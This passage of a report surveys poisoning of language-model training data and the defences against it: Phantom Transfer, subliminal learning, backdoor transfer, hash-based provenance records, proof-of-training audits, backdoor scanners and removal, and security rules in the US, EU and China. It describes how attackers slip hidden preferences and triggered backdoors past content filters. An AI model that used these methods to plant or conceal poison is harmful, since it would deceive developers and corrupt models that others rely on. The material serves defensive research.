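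| After training | Searching the model for a backdoor | Backdoors similar to known ones | That the attacker used a familiar design |
| After training | Tracing a bad answer to its source | The examples or dataset responsible | That the stored data and source labels are complete |

### Filters that read the data

The simplest content filters count words. A made-up trigger that appears in hundreds of examples stands out because ordinary text never contains it. A developer can also ask a language model to judge each example, or have it paraphrase every answer so that the exact wording is lost.

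Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Phantom Transfer* that such filters work on an older kind of attack. When the poisoned examples contained a made-up trigger word, a word count and a model acting as judge each found all of them. They then designed an attack whose poisoned examples contained nothing obvious to find.

The researchers began with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday requests, and had a "teacher" model answer them briefly. They also gave the teacher hidden instructions to love a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers dropped any in which it detected even slight favour towards the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.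 One explains an API as "A software intermediary."

The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each 50 variants of "Name your favourite…". Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named it after training on answers written by Gemma 3, a Google model.

| Target | After deleting a random 10% | After filtering by an informed judge | After paraphrasing |
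|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The researchers had told the informed judge the target, the method and which model wrote the answers, but it still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. No filter in the main comparison flagged more than 6%, and the filters flagged clean examples about as often. The low detection rates aren't surprising, since the attacker had already used a similar judge to remove the obvious cases.

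The paper counts 11 defences that failed, including the random deletion, which was only a control. Some of the others helped. Paraphrasing cut the pro-Reagan answers of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 78% to 24%, which is more than the "marginal" reduction the paper describes. A classifier trained on actual samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have, eliminated the same model's preference for Stalin but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

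The attack also needs far more control over the data than most of those in earlier sections. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. A few hundred Phantom Transfer examples in a large mixture would therefore probably do little. The realistic attacker is a supplier who provides a large part of a fine-tuning set. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the software missed.

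### Hidden traits in AI-written data

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to prefer owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher chooses. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires much the same shift, and the preference comes with it. Other models represent concepts differently, so the numbers don't produce the same shift in them. This would explain why subliminal learning usually fails when teacher and student come from different base models.

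The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. The model did so in 8.9% of its answers before training.

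However, subliminal learning can transmit a backdoor under the right conditions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Student models trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which give more information than finished text. When students learned from finished text alone, the researchers needed 50 times as many sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%.

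Someone who downloads a dataset of finished text is therefore at less risk from subliminal learning than the first figure suggests, especially if their model differs from the one that generated it. But Phantom Transfer works across model families, so using a different model gives less protection against it. Draganov and colleagues suspect it relies on subtle associations of wording that many models share. They could not reproduce the full effect by shifting the teacher's internal activity directly, so the mechanism may differ from the one Blank and colleagues describe.

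An ordinary provenance record for AI-written data leaves out the most important fact, which is the hidden instructions given to the teacher model. "Written by Gemma 3 in answer to the Alpaca requests" is true of both the clean and the poisoned versions, which differ only in those instructions. A useful record would include the instructions, the exact version of the model, and any fine-tuning it had received, though the supplier could lie about all of them. A developer that generates the data itself doesn't have to rely on the supplier, but it does have to trust the teacher model.

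### Records that fix a dataset's contents

A dataset maintainer can make later tampering visible with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many files into one. Suppose a dataset has four pages, on Alaska, California, Montana and Texas. The maintainer hashes each page, then hashes the results in pairs:

*h*₁ = H(Alaska), *h*₂ = H(California), *h*₃ = H(Montana), *h*₄ = H(Texas)

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

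root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The maintainer publishes only the root. If someone changes the area on the Texas page, *h*₄ changes, and so do *h*₃₄ and the root.

The tree also lets the maintainer prove that one page belongs to the dataset without handing over the rest. For the Texas page, the maintainer supplies *h*₃ and *h*₁₂. The user hashes the page, combines the result with *h*₃ and then with *h*₁₂, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, a proof for a dataset of *n* documents takes about log₂ *n* hashes. A proof for the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had after deduplication would take 34 hashes.

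The maintainer can decide what each hash at the bottom of the tree covers. In the audio pipeline of *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), it covers a recording's identifier, label and files together, so switching a label changes the root. The training software checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The hashes in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also cover each example's source, licence and preprocessing record.

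A Merkle tree can also narrow down where a change happened. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) gives each column of a table its own branch. If an attacker alters one label among 100,000 rows, a developer can use the tree to find the altered entry, whereas a hash of the whole file would show only that something had changed. For a finished model, the same method identifies which block of weights changed.

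A dishonest maintainer could still show different roots to different users, or quietly replace an old one. Certificate transparency addresses a similar problem with website certificates by listing them in public logs that allow additions but no deletions. *Atlas* (2025) applies this idea to AI. Each organisation that handles a dataset or model submits a signed description of what it received and what it did. The log stores these descriptions in a Merkle tree and can link each stage to the one before, so a user can trace a model back through its training. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does something similar for the records of a single training pipeline, publishing the root on a blockchain so that nobody can later change the records unnoticed.

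Publishers can sign finished models too. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, much as a C2PA credential can do for a dataset.

Documentation formats serve a different purpose, and most of what they contain is description:

- Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and fields in a form that software can read. It has a place for each file's hash.
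- SPDX, a standard for listing the components of software, has a dataset profile that covers matters such as how someone collected the data and its known biases. It can also include hashes.
- The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has a provenance standard that covers a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. It is mainly a set of descriptive fields.

Only the hashes in such a document tie it to the actual bytes. Without them, someone could attach an accurate description of last year's dataset to this year's altered copy, and the document would look just as complete.

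None of these records would expose a Phantom Transfer dataset, since its supplier could publish a correct root and sign it.

### Checks during training

A published hash lets others check that a dataset hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that a developer trained on it. An employee could add poisoned examples at the last minute, or a company could give an auditor a cleaner dataset than the one it used.

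Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The starting weights and the order of the data depend on a number, the seed, which the developer has to calculate from the dataset itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand)

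Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and *s*_rand is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset later that fits the same saved models.

The auditor then uses the fact that a model predicts text best just after training on it. If the developer declared a batch of text but skipped it, the next saved model won't show this temporary improvement on that batch. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, the new checks used 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They can't detect extra data that nobody declared, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To find undeclared data, the auditor has to repeat suspicious parts of the training and compare the results.

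Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors. All 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would fit into one of the 18,000 training steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method that checks for such insertions after every training step. The auditor starts from the same model as the trainer and repeats the step with the declared data, but updates only the last layers. If these layers differ from the trainer's by more than normal variation, the auditor rejects the step. The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. When 10% of a batch was secretly poisoned, the auditor could detect it from the final layer alone in three of the models. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the final layer showed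 a difference only when 50% was poisoned, though checking a few more layers helped.

The check was up to three times faster than the training step, so an auditor who checks every step must still repeat at least a third of the work. It also requires identical hardware, and the researchers haven't tried it on pretraining or larger models. Newer schemes tie such checks to the records described above. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset, and a committee can replay training steps and check them against those roots. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it used only examples from the recorded dataset without revealing which ones.

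These methods address dishonest or compromised trainers. They don't help if the poison came from the web, because it is then part of the declared data, and an auditor who repeats a training step gets the same poisoned update and accepts it.

### Searching a finished model

A developer who downloads someone else's model may have no access to its training data and can only examine the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases that could be triggers. It did worse on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

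Other methods depend on what the developer already suspects. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing such tools, reports that trying a list of candidate phrases identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the list has to contain the trigger. Three methods that built a trigger from scratch never found the real one. They produced strings that made the models misbehave in general, which a developer could mistake for the backdoor.

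A partial clue may be enough to start an investigation. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts close in meaning to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the top-ranked phrases were about being deployed.

Phantom Transfer models are harder to assess because a preference isn't obviously a fault. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, another model judged that "something is off" in every test of the pro-Reagan models, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean model. They also made a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questions were much less effective at detecting this version, and Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either version from the clean model.

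### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

An investigator has more evidence once someone has seen an attack work. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for tracing such attacks on image and malware classifiers. The method groups training examples that affect the model's parameters in similar ways, then tests whether the model would still make the observed mistake without a given group. If it would, the method discards that group. It repeats this until only the examples responsible for the mistake remain.

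Across six types of attack, more than 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it flagged over 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Working with groups was important because one poisoned example has little effect by itself. An older method that estimated each example's influence scored below 69% on both measures for a small image dataset, and had not finished after 15 days on a large one. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the group method did less well when the training data was unbalanced, as web data usually is.

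The method identifies poisoned examples but doesn't show who poisoned them. To trace a poisoned picture to the supplier or server it came from, the developer needs a provenance record for that picture. The developer also needs to have kept all its training data and the input that exposed the attack.

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds tracing into the language model itself. The method gives each dataset a tag during fine-tuning and trains the model to add the right tag to its answer when the prompt contains a special debugging marker. This is in effect a backdoor used for a helpful purpose. Two 8-billion-parameter models identified the correct dataset out of five about 96% of the time on average.

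A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters, applied to the answers from outside the model, did slightly better at 98%. The five datasets covered subjects as different as medical questions and invented authors, so much of the task may have been recognising the subject. The built-in tags had a clearer advantage when answers were single letters, which gave outside methods little text to analyse. Built-in tagging also worked with 199 separate tags for the invented authors.

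The main experiments don't include a poisoned dataset, so it isn't clear whether a tag would lead to the poison or to an honest dataset on the same subject. A developer also can't add tags to a model after training, and Mo and colleagues don't know whether the method would work with millions of sources. If one tag covered a whole web crawl, it would reveal almost nothing about which site was responsible. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

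### Repair without retraining

Deleting a poisoned source from storage does not change a model that has already learned from it. DebugLM's tags let a developer block the source. Adding a dataset's tag to the prompt made the models refuse nearly all questions related to that dataset and almost none of the others. This takes effect immediately, but it also blocks good answers the model learned from the dataset, and the poison stays in the weights.

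Blocking a known trigger phrase is less reliable. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the planted backdoors. Disabling the parts of a model that recognise the trigger may not work either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the model from switching language. Some features elsewhere in the model did control the language switch, so a repair has to target those.

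A short period of further training removes a backdoor more effectively when the developer knows the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in six models. They then trained each model on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained one trigger followed by a normal continuation. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough to remove the backdoor. Training on clean text without the trigger did not remove it.

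Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others that the researchers had not targeted. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. But nearly all the backdoors in the experiment used the same type of trigger, three unusual words, and most came from the same training procedure. An attacker's backdoor might have much less in common with the developer's than these had with each other.

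These repairs are most convincing when the developer knows the trigger and can test whether it still works. A developer who has identified only a bad supplier may not know what the model learned from the supplier's data. Retraining without that data is then the safer choice, provided the developer recorded which documents came from that supplier.

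## Which security rules ask for provenance checks?

Several governments now treat the origin of training data as a security matter, but few of their rules require checks for poisoned data. The most detailed advice, from the US National Security Agency and its partners, is voluntary. The EU has a binding rule on data poisoning, but it covers only high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. China's standards, in effect since November 2025, call for the most thorough source records, though most of the checks they require are for illegal content.

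### The allied agencies' guidance

*AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025, names split-view and frontrunning poisoning and divides the defence between a dataset's maintainer and the developers who use it. It recommends that the maintainer counter split-view poisoning by publishing hashes for developers to check, periodically downloading the items again, and removing or flagging any that have changed.

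Under the guidance, the developer should sign the data after downloading it and keep it in a signed database that allows additions but, where feasible, no deletions. If the database fails a certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and search for changes.

The guidance recommends random ordering and a review period, the two defences against frontrunning that Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia. It also advises developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. Wikimedia's public plans include neither defence, so a developer would have to find someone else to verify a snapshot.

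The guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this won't stop a simple backdoor, though it may still help against false claims. The guidance also gives 6.5% as the maximum share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but Carlini and colleagues had calculated it as a minimum.

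None of this guidance is mandatory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote it, announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. These organisations mostly use AI, and few pretrain large models. They could still affect developers as customers, because the guidance tells them to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data".

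NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025) classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them, providing a common vocabulary intended to inform other standards. NIST describes the report as voluntary guidelines for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI.

### Europe's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards body, makes the clearest demand for source records as a defence against poisoning. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) appeared in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so those who use public training data "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it.

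Under a separate provision, this record "should" include at least the source, such as the web address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a developer could meet the standard with a much vaguer record, perhaps one that named only a public dataset.

Recording the download date matters when someone reports an attack. Suppose an attacker bought the hobbyist's expired domain on 1 March and replaced the map of US states. If a developer's log shows that it downloaded the map on 10 January, the developer knows its copy is older than the attack. If it recorded only the dataset's name, it can't tell, and may have to discard the map or retrain unnecessarily. The standard also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of any model components they release, but has no equivalent requirement for training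 data.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. Adoption doesn't make the standard law, though a contract could still require compliance with it. Estonia's listing, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), names no related EU directive or regulation, which suggests that following the standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act. Britain plans to align its voluntary code on AI security with the standard, according to Wired-Gov.

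### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Two articles of the EU's AI Act come close to requiring provenance checks. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. Their datasets must also be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article is mainly about data quality and bias, though a poisoned example would often count as an error.

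Article 15(5), as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This applies only "where appropriate", and the article doesn't name hashes, logs or any other method, so a provider could argue that filtering was enough.

The requirement on pre-trained components could be harder to satisfy. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model has to consider poison in that model as well as in its own data, but it will rarely be able to inspect the other developer's training set.

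Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

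The delay won't necessarily make the duties clearer. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares Article 15 with machine-learning research and finds shortcomings in that article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Articles 10 and 15 don't apply to most of the models in this report's earlier examples. Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice describes how. The chapter's security commitments mainly cover model theft and unauthorised access. It lists filtering and cleaning training data as one possible safety measure, but it doesn't commit signatories to recording the source of each page.

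The Act's documentation rules go a little further. Since August 2025, most providers of general-purpose models have had to keep a description of the type and provenance of their data and of how they detected unsuitable sources. Regulators can request this description, but a general one could meet the requirement without revealing any altered files.

### China's source records and sampling tests

China has regulated training data since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* traces the later security rules on data sources to Article 7(1) of the Measures, which requires data and base models to have lawful sources. This requirement does little to stop an attacker who posts poisoned data on a legitimate site.

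The details are in technical standards. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024 and based a national standard on it, GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, titled *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers training data in more depth.

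Both standards took effect on 1 November 2025. The T in GB/T marks them as recommended, but GB/T 45654 supports the official registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that needs to register has a strong reason to comply.

GB/T 45654 sets numerical limits on illegal and "unhealthy" content, which includes subversion, pornography, discrimination and intellectual property infringement. A developer must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is unacceptable. It must then filter all the data. In the final assessment, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

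These tests would almost never find a small poisoning attack. If 250 of the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had after deduplication were poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 9,700 chance of containing even one. The 10% sample would contain about 25, but the software checks for prohibited content, which a page of gibberish doesn't contain. A false claim might count as "false and harmful information", one of the listed risks, if the checker recognised it as false.

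The source records are more useful against poisoning. Under GB/T 45652, developers must attach the source web address to each sample taken from a website. For data from other organisations, they must keep the dataset's name and the contract or licence. Assessors using GB/T 45654 check at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself for records such as timestamps and sources.

GB/T 45654 also requires a developer that downloads data from a list of links to treat that data as if it had collected it itself. The developer would therefore need its own collection records for every picture it downloaded from a list like LAION's. Neither standard requires it to check the pictures against the maintainer's hashes, so the records would show when a swapped picture arrived but not that someone had swapped it.

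Another rule fits web data poorly. GB/T 45652 requires several sources for each type of data, with at least 1% of the data coming from each source. This limits each type to 100 sources, but one Common Crawl archive draws on 40 million hosts. The rule seems workable only if a developer counts an entire crawl as one source.

China's standards address poisoning unevenly. GB/T 45652 recommends that developers find poisoned data and repair or remove it, whether it degrades a model or causes errors on particular inputs. This is optional in the assessment, but developers must look for fabricated or altered content in fine-tuning data for specialised fields. GB/T 45654 also requires regular inspections of the model for backdoors. Assessors check that the developer has a detection method and records of using it, but the standard doesn't specify how well the method must work.

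| Rule | Source records | Checks for poison | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied agencies' guidance | Recommended, in a signed log | Recommended | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None required | Describes attacks and defences | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Source required; address and time recommended | Requires checks and cleaning of data | Voluntary unless a contract or law adopts it |
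| AI Act Articles 10 and 15(5) | Origin of data | Required where appropriate | Law, but not yet applicable |
| China's Interim Measures | Lawful sources, with no set form of record | None specified | Binding |
| GB/T 45654 and 45652 | Required, including web addresses | Mixed: some required, some optional | Recommended, but used in registration |

### Two developers, two sets of gaps

Suppose two developers each assemble a dataset about US geography. One carefully follows only the EU's copyright rules, and the other carefully follows only the allied agencies' guidance.

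| What the developer finds | Copyright rules only | Security guidance only |
|---|---|---|
| A map that an attacker swapped after buying an expired domain | Accepts it, because the page is freely accessible | Rejects it if the list includes hashes |
| A newspaper article whose publisher has opted out | Excludes it | May collect it |
| An exact copy of an atlas on a known piracy site | Excludes it | May accept it if its hash matches a trusted copy |
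| The hobbyist's signed page with false areas | Accepts it | May accept it |

A developer that follows only copyright rules has no reason to check whether the map was swapped. If someone reports the attack a year later, the developer's public summary won't show which version it downloaded, while a developer that follows only the security guidance can look up the file and its date. But that second developer may have trained on the newspaper's article without permission, and the newspaper could use the developer's log to help prove it.

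Following both sets of rules would still not reliably keep out the hobbyist's page. Checking whether other websites agree with it, as the agencies suggest, might catch it, unless an attacker had posted the same claim in comments on thousands of sites.

The two sets of duties can also conflict. A copyright complaint may require a developer to delete a work, while the security guidance recommends a database whose entries are never deleted. A signed list of removals could satisfy both, but neither set of rules states this explicitly.

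### Cost, small developers and paperwork

Companies object that such rules cost too much, and EU lawmakers have partly agreed. In their regulation, they attribute the postponement to late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". That burden comes from the whole AI Act, and nobody seems to have published an estimate for provenance checks alone.

Keeping the records is probably easy. A crawler already has the address and time of each download, and a 32-byte hash for each of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents would take up about 310 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Acting on the records is harder, because strict hash checks also discard many harmless images.

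Small developers have a stronger complaint. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't afford the necessary checks not to use web-crawled data until some system for establishing trust exists. If taken literally, this advice would leave pretraining on the web to large companies, and everyone else would have to rely on those companies' assurances about the data without being able to see it.

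ETSI exempts academics whose systems are purely for research, acknowledges that some provisions suit open-source models less well, and lets organisations that deploy AI weigh the cost of each control. The EU has extended some of its concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones. These exceptions lower costs without reducing the risk, since a backdoor works the same way in a small company's model. Sharing the work would help more, because once a maintainer hashes a dataset, every small developer can use the hashes. However, the maintainer may also be a volunteer with no budget.

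These rules could also produce documents without improving security. A supplier that has never looked for poison can truthfully certify that it knows of none in its data. In China, an assessor may find a complete record of backdoor inspections that used an ineffective method. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated GB/T 45654, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

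Defenders of the rules could reply that outsiders can test some of these documents. An assessor can pick 1,000 entries from a log and compare them with the stored pages, or with Common Crawl's copies from the same dates. The agencies also want suppliers to support claims about their filters with evidence such as test results, but concede that filtering is still a "best-effort endeavor" with no agreed method. A regulator could plant harmless test examples in a copy of the data and count how many the developer's filters catch, though none of the rules described here requires this.
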